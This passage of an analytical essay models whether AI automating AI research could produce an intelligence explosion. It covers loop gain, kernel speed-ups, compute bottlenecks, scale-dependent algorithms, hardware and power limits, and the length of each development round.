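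Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree mainly because they lack strong evidence (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). A company could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing its spending on each part of research and measuring how much each new model speeds up the work.

### Why a kernel-driven spurt fades

Everything so far treats algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity. In practice AI helps more with some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing the cost of training into two parts that add up:

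1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₂ is the efficiency of the kernels that agents can speed up, A₁ is the efficiency of everything else, and AI improves only A₂. A 1% improvement in A₂ then raises overall efficiency by 1% times the kernels' share of the total cost. That share shrinks as the kernels get faster. This is Amdahl's law again, but here the shrinking share weakens the feedback as well as the gain.

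In the following invented example, these kernels initially take up 60% of a training run. The last column multiplies their remaining share by 0.56 to show how strong the loop would be if AI could improve only these kernels.

| Kernel speed-up so far | Speed-up of the run | Gain from the latest doubling | Kernels' remaining share | Loop gain through kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | 60% | 0.34 |
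| 2× | 1.43 | 1.43 | 43% | 0.24 |
| 4× | 1.82 | 1.27 | 27% | 0.15 |
| 8× | 2.11 | 1.16 | 16% | 0.09 |
| 16× | 2.29 | 1.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

Even if AI doubled the speed of the kernels at ever shorter intervals, the run could never become more than 2.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress speeds up while the part that AI can improve is still large, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the rest.

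A hardware limit can end the spurt sooner. If the chip let these kernels double in speed only once, the run would stop at 1.43.

A stronger initial loop would not help for long. If the overall loop gain were 1.5, the gain through kernels alone would start at 0.9 and then fall.

Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a web game based on these equations, lets players try this by running an AI company. Its developers chose the numbers for teaching rather than prediction. They came to think that self-improvement may come in spurts and that the scarcest input tends to determine its speed.

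A spurt could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI may not be as good at other work. Progress might then speed up in programming, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check, while the wider economy changes much more slowly. Kernel-writing is a clear example of an ability that could improve this way.

### How far one kernel gain compounds

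This example follows one gain from that table through the whole loop, assuming AI helps in every part of research. Agents double the speed of kernels that take 60% of a run, which makes the run 1.43 times as fast. This gain is illustrative and far larger than the 1% saving that Google reported for Gemini.

Suppose first that the gain works like a permanent 43% increase in the company's chips, and that the company uses all of it to train better models. The next model then scores about 2.3 ECI points higher than it otherwise would have. Each point raises research effort by 8.7%, so effort rises by about 22%. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 22% too, which improves the model after that, and the cycle repeats.

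| | Gain in this round | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| First round of feedback | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| Second | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| Third | 1.07 | 2.08 |
| Fourth | 1.04 | 2.16 |
| All later rounds together | 1.05 | 2.26 |

The company ends up with about 2.3 times the effective compute it would have had without the faster kernels. Its ordinary progress continues as well, but this gain has nothing more to add. In general:

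total gain = initial gain^(1 / (1 − loop gain))

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the initial speed-up is worth about four months of progress and the total speed-up about nine. By the same formula, AlphaEvolve's 1% gain becomes 2.3%, which is an increase from about three days of progress to just over a week.

The result is different if the kernel gain counts as ordinary algorithmic progress, which uses up ideas. The company then jumps to a level of efficiency it would otherwise have reached later, but its next improvements are as hard to find as they would have been at that later stage. If λ and β are equal and between 0.5 and 1, growth after the jump is about 7–14% slower than before. The company stays ahead for a while, but its lead gradually disappears if its staff and chips keep growing as they would have anyway.

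I think the first treatment is more accurate for kernels, because a faster matrix multiplication doesn't use up ideas for better optimizers or training data. But the gain isn't permanent, because new chips and model designs need new kernels, so 2.3 is better read as an upper estimate at this loop gain.

### What changes when the loop gain passes 1

The total depends heavily on the loop gain, especially near 1. All the rows below start from the same 1.43-fold speed-up.

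| Loop gain | Total after four rounds of feedback | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.56 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 35 |
| 1 | 5.9 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 14 | No limit |

At 0.9, the loop still doesn't sustain itself, but the kernel gain eventually grows to 35-fold. A company in that position might struggle for quite some time to tell this from a real takeoff. At exactly 1, every round is the same size, and above 1, each round is larger than the last.

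The kernel speed-up is the same in every row and doesn't move the company from one row to another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches this result with a separate model. It uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder, which works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The threshold is again 1. In its basic model, chips, money and other things that only make research faster leave the ratio unchanged, so progress can be very rapid below the threshold and look quite ordinary just above it.

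The argument from kernels to takeoff has a serious problem. If the loop gain is below 1, a kernel speed-up increases progress by only a limited amount. If it is above 1, ordinary algorithmic progress would accelerate anyway, and faster kernels only make the acceleration start sooner. The argument therefore depends on whether the AI systems that write kernels also raise the loop gain by contributing more to research with each new generation.

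Even if the ratio rose above 1, acceleration might not last. Burtsev shows that if a line of research has a limit, ideas near it become so hard to find that the ratio falls below 1 again. A fundamentally new approach could move the limit and start another phase of acceleration.

### Loops that the 0.56 leaves out

The calibration covers only one loop, in which efficiency gains increase capability and greater capability leads to further efficiency gains through research. Other loops could add to this effect, and some involve kernels directly.

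Faster inference kernels let the same chips run more AI researchers, who may then find ways to make inference faster still. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model as a second loop and show that it could push the total across both loops above 1 even if the main loop alone falls short. They think the second loop is weak at present because METR's agents made little further progress on the NanoGPT speedrun after spending a few thousand dollars.

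Companies also learn from each other, so in Burtsev's model every company can be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it. If two identical companies each have a loop gain of 0.56 from their own work, and improvements at each also feed into research at the other with a gain of 0.45, the combined gain is 1.01. The 0.56 probably already includes some of this sharing, since the return to research comes from industry-wide data, so adding the full 0.45 would count that part twice. Secrecy between companies would weaken this loop, while published papers, open models and staff who change jobs would strengthen it.

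A better model also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the others and have not yet estimated its strength. The loop could speed up AI progress a great deal even if the software loop stayed at 0.56, but its pace would be limited by how fast companies could build data centres and fill them with chips.

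## Experiments, chips and power

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but those copies also need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. If the number of experiments can't grow, adding a huge number of AI researchers may achieve little.

### Why ideas need experiments

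Even a skilled researcher can't reliably tell from the code whether a new optimizer will train a better model. Of the 700 or so changes that Karpathy's agent tried, about 680 didn't help. Testing a kernel takes little time on one GPU, but testing a training method requires training a model with it.

Experiments therefore use a great deal of compute. On the estimate given earlier, they took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for several Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company with automated research would use 35% of its compute on experiments and 5–10% on running the AI researchers. On that forecast, experiments may need several times as many chips as the AI researchers do.

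### Substitutes and complements

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. A careful researcher may need fewer tests because she designs them better, tries ideas on smaller models first and drops weak ideas early. At some point, though, the remaining ideas all need testing.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. If research labour and experimental compute have equal weight and both start at 1, then:

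research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research effort. At exactly 1, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. At 0, it is the smaller of the two.

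Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experimental compute stays the same. If σ is 2.58, ρ is 0.613. Labour then contributes 100^0.613, or 16.8, and compute contributes 1. Raising their average, 8.9, to the power 1/0.613 gives a 35-fold rise in research effort. If σ is 0, research effort doesn't rise, because the company already had as many ideas as it had the compute to test.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
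|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 35× | No limit |
| 1 | 10× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1× | 1× |

Discovery speeds up by less than this when researchers duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, a 35-fold rise in effort makes discovery about six times as fast.

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value to present the economists' case for a bottleneck, and finds that even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. A year's progress would then take about 12 days, so a compute bottleneck can rule out growth that accelerates forever and still allow a fast takeoff.

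Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, which is a good objection to a very low σ. If σ were 0.5, the extra compute would have become almost useless long ago. The objection is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments near full scale, because the largest models have grown too.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covered one company in one year.

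Their method relies on prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should use far more compute per employee. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2.58 will use six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of 0 will use the same amount.

They estimated σ in two ways. Treating raw compute as the input gives 2.58. Counting near-frontier experiments instead (research compute divided by the compute of a full training run) gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because the price of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose even faster than wages as models grew.

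Whether software alone could sustain an acceleration depends on which of them is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1 and AI does all the research, λ must exceed β, as in the last section. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and the answer changes completely.

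The data are also weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with experiments taking 90% of research and development compute, although the two sources may define "training" differently. The method depends on changes over time, so the exact fraction doesn't matter. But because they held it constant, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the second estimate shows only how headcount varied with prices and the size of training runs.

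The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the 0.89 result qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold, while the first estimate is above it. At 0.89, a hundredfold rise in labour would increase research effort about 7-fold instead of 35-fold.

Later work hasn't settled whether compute is a bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence mixed. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in October and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

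### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get the evidence this debate lacks. The most direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted, and no AI company appears to have published one.

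They note that it would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of human staff, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey probably wouldn't settle much. By the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.47 if σ is 2.58, 1.41 if it is 1, and 1.33 if it is 0.5, and no manager could tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 35, 10 and 2, which would be easy to distinguish. Only AI agents make an experiment of that size affordable, so the second design looks the most promising.

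For now, forecasters have to assume a value for σ. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a model in which σ is 1 and progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles a company's research labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. The extra labour also makes each chip more useful, which gives the company a reason to buy more. If it doubles its compute as well, progress becomes twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli applies his model to that assessment and, after allowing for added compute, puts AI's share below 50%.

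### How far faster kernels loosen the bottleneck

A faster kernel lets each chip run more experiments, so AI systems that write kernels are working on the bottleneck itself. This is a good reply for people who expect kernels to drive a takeoff.

The reply is correct, and it matters most when compute is scarcest. The table shows how much research effort rises when better kernels make every experiment faster, assuming that AI has already multiplied research labour by 100. The three speed-ups are AlphaEvolve's gain on Gemini, a rise in utilisation from 40% to 55%, and one from 40% to the chip's theoretical peak.

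| Speed-up of all experiments | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| 2.5 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 2.5 |

If labour and experiments are strict complements, the whole speed-up turns into extra research, but if they are good substitutes, hardly any of it does, because the company has plenty of labour and wasn't short of experiments.

If labour and experiments are strict complements, a company with 100 times as much labour needs 100 times as many experiments. Better kernels can provide at most 2.5 times as many if chips start at 40% utilisation, because of the roofline limit on each chip, and 1.38 times is more realistic. Some experiments probably run well below 40%, since engineers are unlikely to tune kernels carefully for a design they may drop next week. At 20%, the ceiling would be 5 times, but a company can make this gain only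 once.

The gain can also disappear if the company makes its full training run larger. Suppose research compute is a third of the compute in a full run, and researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of that run's size. They can then run 333 experiments. Kernels that are 1.38 times as fast raise this to 460. But if the company also uses the faster kernels to make its next full run 1.38 times larger, each experiment has to grow in proportion, and the number falls back to 333.

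Better algorithms, like better kernels, get more out of experimental compute, and they can improve much further. If they let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers on the same chips, both inputs grow together, and a low σ need not stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu object that better algorithms also make the largest training run more powerful, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. This objection is decisive only if experiments must keep pace with the largest run. An AI system that could predict large-scale results from smaller tests would ease the bottleneck without new chips or kernels.

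### Algorithms that need large training runs

Small tests can miss algorithms that help mainly in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

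The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of quality, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. For a higher level, it needed 29 times less. They then extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2023:

| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
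|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
| All the others they included | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with the size of the training run. On this trend, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. If runs had stopped growing then, the advantage would have stayed near that level.

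This makes the pace of algorithmic progress hard to define. A company that discovered nothing new and trained the same kind of transformer on more compute every year would see its efficiency grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. If the supply of new chips stopped, the gains relative to the LSTM would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to discover another advance like the transformer, since they might never test it at a large enough scale to see its advantage.

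These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one at 2023 scale. The total also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better data and many small innovations might explain.

Past growth in chips may have inflated the measured return to research, which would make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach estimates progress at 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In their calibration, 2.5-fold progress gives a loop gain of 0.47, and 1.5-fold would give 0.21. The lower figure is pessimistic, because a company whose compute stopped growing would still have the large clusters it had already built.

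Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the bias exists but thinks it is small. AI companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier, so compute has had little time to grow. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and another a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, which suggests a gain of 3.3 times. When the company tests the new algorithms at the old scale, the gain is 2.5 times.

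Even that correction lowers the return to research by about a quarter, which would reduce the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.43. But Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, and only the companies have the real ones.

### Algorithms have dominated, but they used a lot of compute

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, while compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

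Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These include models that advanced the frontier. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much.

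This is evidence against the strongest reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results, that algorithms improve only as fast as training runs grow, but it doesn't show that algorithms improve without more compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

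A final training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost a little over 1% of one quarter's spending. It would take about 13,000 B300 chips 100 days at 40% utilisation, which comes to about $120 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. The rest of the spending goes to serving users, running AI agents, experiments and other training. Kaplan's two statements are therefore compatible. Better algorithms produced most of the gains, and finding them took a large and growing number of chips.

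### How fast chips and electricity can grow

The world's AI computing power has reached the equivalent of about 20 million NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that pace, a 1.38-fold kernel speed-up has the same effect as a little over three months of growth in chips. But compute would take almost four years to rise a hundredfold and match the hundredfold rise in labour.

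A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had been able to outbid everyone else, it could in principle have increased its compute 7- to 10-fold without any new chips. The physical supply of compute therefore limits the industry much more tightly than it limits the leading company, and a company that believed it was close to a takeoff would have good reason to pay almost any price for a larger share.

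Money is another limit. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. R&D World cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the whole industry will invest $7.6 trillion in compute, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031, or about $1.3 trillion a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year from $40 billion, it alone would pass that average in about two and a half years. That growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

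Chips also need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20 million of them would need 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors, before counting cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real total for the chips is probably lower. At the H100's efficiency, another year of 3.3-fold growth would require 32 more gigawatts. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and building a power station often takes longer. Developers also cancel or delay some projects, so announced capacity doesn't reliably predict how many chips will be running a year later.

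A kernel speed-up needs none of this. Once engineers have tested a new kernel, they can install it on every chip of the right type within days. This is an advantage, but each speed-up leaves less room for further improvement. A new data centre doesn't reduce that room, and it adds chips that can also benefit from later speed-ups.

### The loops through chip design, factories and revenue

AI can also help increase the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops that do this, in addition to the one through software. In the first, AI designs better chips, which train better AI. In the second, AI and robots build and run chip factories and the mines and transport that supply them.

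| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself after full automation | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

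Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Even so, by its estimates the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, double their output whenever their number doubles, and better designs raise it further. In software, by contrast, ideas get harder to find.

The chip-design loop has already begun in a small way, since Google uses AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs. Forethought estimates that each doubling of chip research effort has produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. But that effort included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less.

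A better chip design also takes time to spread, because it doesn't improve the chips that companies already own. Suppose a company's computing power would have grown 3.3-fold in the next year, with chips bought during the year supplying 70% of the total at the end. If AI makes each of those new chips twice as fast as planned, the total will be 1.7 times what it would have been. That gain is more than kernels can realistically add at 40% utilisation, but it comes a year after the first new chips arrive, and they arrive many months after AI finishes the design.

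The calibration in the last section also implies a threshold for the revenue loop, in which income from better models pays for more chips. As with research effort, each ECI point has to raise the company's budget by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself without better algorithms. This assumes twice the money buys twice the compute, which may hold for one company. But when every company tries to buy more chips at once, prices rise until new factories open.

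Nobody has measured how much an ECI point adds to a company's budget. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors have funded most of the spending. The loop therefore depends heavily on what investors expect from future models. Investors can provide money within weeks if they believe a takeoff is near, and withdraw it just as quickly.

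## How long each round of improvement takes

A company with plenty of chips, money and AI researchers still has to wait for its training runs to finish. The equations behind the loop gain leave out this wait and assume that efficiency rises smoothly, with every small gain speeding up research immediately. In practice, a company must design, train, test and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one.

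Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worked out how this wait affects an intelligence explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and its speaker. The sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop, and if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Listeners often can't hear such short steps, so a smooth curve describes them well enough. But a round of AI development can take months or years, and a smooth curve may be badly wrong for steps that long.

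### When growth can reach infinity

Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. He borrows the term from the study of epidemics, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the amounts that they add to capability. Capability goes to infinity by some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if both of these conditions hold:

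- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

If the times taken by successive rounds have no finite sum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the total gain can't exceed it even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite sum and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and take capability past every level.

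Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n of a year. The rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. If round n takes 1/n² of a year instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months, and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough for a singularity, even though they keep getting smaller.

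### A fixed round and a halving one

The conditions can lead to different results, as in this example of two hypothetical companies that both start with a capability of 1. Company A's rounds always last three months, and each adds the square of the company's current capability. Company B's first round also lasts three months, but each later round takes half as long as the one before and adds 0.1.

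| Rounds completed | Company A: months elapsed | Company A: capability | Company B: months elapsed | Company B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 | 5.25 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,806 | 5.63 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 30 | A number with 209 digits | 5.99 | 2.0 |

Company A's capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In a continuous model with the same rule, capability would reach infinity after three months, when Company A has only doubled its capability.

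Company B's capability does reach infinity, because its rounds add up to exactly six months and its gains have no limit. But after 20 rounds, with 15 seconds of the six months left, its capability has only tripled, and it has to finish the next round in seven and a half seconds. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar sequence in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and double the computers' speed, they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months and so on, and the speed reaches infinity after four years.

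Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can make rounds arbitrarily short. A minimum length would prevent Company B's capability from reaching infinity in a finite time, but it would not necessarily make progress slow. If no round could take less than a day, Company B would reach that minimum in its eighth round and then gain 0.1 in capability each day. If each round instead multiplied capability by 1.1, capability would double about once a week.

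Shrinking doubling times are therefore not a sign of a singularity. Company A initially takes three months to double its capability. Its fourth round still takes three months, but capability rises 43-fold, which is a doubling every 17 days.

### Three meanings of "explosion"

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" for different outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues use it for progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which can happen without capability becoming infinite.

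Ord separates growth into exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and growth towards a singularity. In the table, all three start at 1 and grow by about 10% in the first month.

| Kind of growth | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 10% every month | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Faster than exponential: 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on | 5.8 | 34 | 310 |
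| Towards a singularity: growth rate proportional to capability | 2.5 | 10 | Infinite after 10 months |

The middle row is Ord's own example. Its growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. An economist who saw these monthly figures might expect one, because in the usual economic models all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. After nine months capability is more than three times as high as in the bottom row, and after two years it is about 80 million times its starting level.

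When rounds have a minimum length, an explosion normally takes the form of this middle kind of growth. Ord thinks it would come in phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability nears some limit. If each round always doubles capability, shortening rounds from a year to a month raises yearly growth from 2-fold to about 4,100-fold.

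A fast takeoff, as defined here, therefore doesn't require a singularity. Ord warns that progress could become dangerously fast even if AI only sped up the existing trend tenfold, which would bring a decade of progress each year. In a July interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, didn't expect a mathematical singularity either. Ord quotes his 2003 remark that it is hard to see how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world.

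These outcomes would be hard to distinguish using data. Exponential growth in effective compute, for instance, looks like a straight line on the ECI. A singularity would show up on both scales, but its two conditions concern the whole infinite sequence of rounds, so measurements over a few years can't confirm or rule it out. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for a singularity. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

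### What faster training removes from a round

Ord finds the length of each round decisive, and a faster kernel can reduce it by shortening the training run. The size of the reduction depends on what else happens in the round.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading company's training run takes about three months and that its frontier models are one to two years apart. The table assumes that a round takes one year, including Forethought's three months of training. The rest of the split is a guess that chips are busy for half of the time spent on experiments, and that researchers spend the other half preparing tests and interpreting results.

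| Part of the round | Now | Final training twice as fast | Experiments' computing also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 7 months | 7 months | 5.25 months |
| Final training | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Evaluation | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Deployment | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 12 months | 10.5 months | 8.75 months |

Doubling the speed of the final run shortens the round by 12.5%, from 12 months to 10.5. A second doubling brings the total to 9.75 months and a third to about 9.4, but it never falls below nine because the rest of the round still takes that long. This is an example of Amdahl's law, and it means that faster training alone can't fit an unlimited number of rounds into a finite time.

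Hardware limits how much time faster kernels can save. If the training run starts at 40% utilisation, perfect kernels would shorten the round to 10.2 months. A more realistic rise to 55% would save about 25 days, and the 1% cut in training time from AlphaEvolve would save about one day.

A company may instead keep the round at a year and train a bigger model, which is how companies have normally used efficiency gains. If training were twice as fast, that model would score about 4.5 ECI points higher.

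Real rounds also overlap, because researchers keep looking for better algorithms while a model trains. Overlap lets a company release models more often than once per round, but it doesn't remove the delay between finding an improvement and having a model trained with it.

### Rounds that need no new model

Some loops are much faster than others. Ord gives times of decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines, months for better ways to train a model from scratch, and seconds for changes to a scaffold. A new scaffold can make a model perform much better without any new training, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's kernel task.

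Improving inference kernels is one of these fast loops. AI agents can find and test a faster kernel within a day, and once the company installs it, the same chips can immediately run more agents. Forethought lists such improvements, along with better prompts and tool use, as a way that a very fast takeoff might happen without retraining.

Hardware limits how much kernels can improve, so a loop that changed only kernels would fail Ord's condition on gains, however short its rounds became. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but is very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same. Training new models leaves far more room for improvement, but each round takes a long time. A company would therefore have to run the faster loops inside this slower one, which would set the overall pace.

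Post-training, which means further training a model that a company already has, may offer a middle way because it avoids starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could improve the same model this way several times. They add that nobody knows how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an intelligence explosion.

### Can training runs shrink fast enough?

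Forethought made the best counter-argument before Ord's paper came out. Forethought accepts that companies will have to keep retraining, but argues that training runs will get shorter as progress speeds up. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given capability, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time.

Forethought's rough central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of whole rounds of improvement, the company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of every five, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two, so retraining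 slows the acceleration much more.

This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI automates research while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the time until capability reaches infinity in that model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

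| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the middle row, retraining triples the time if runs start at 100 days and doubles it if they start at 30. Besides the wait for runs to finish, retraining causes delay by taking half of the compute that would otherwise go to research. Faster kernels could shorten runs, but not enough to move from one column to the next. A 1.38-fold speed-up cuts a 100-day run to 72 days.

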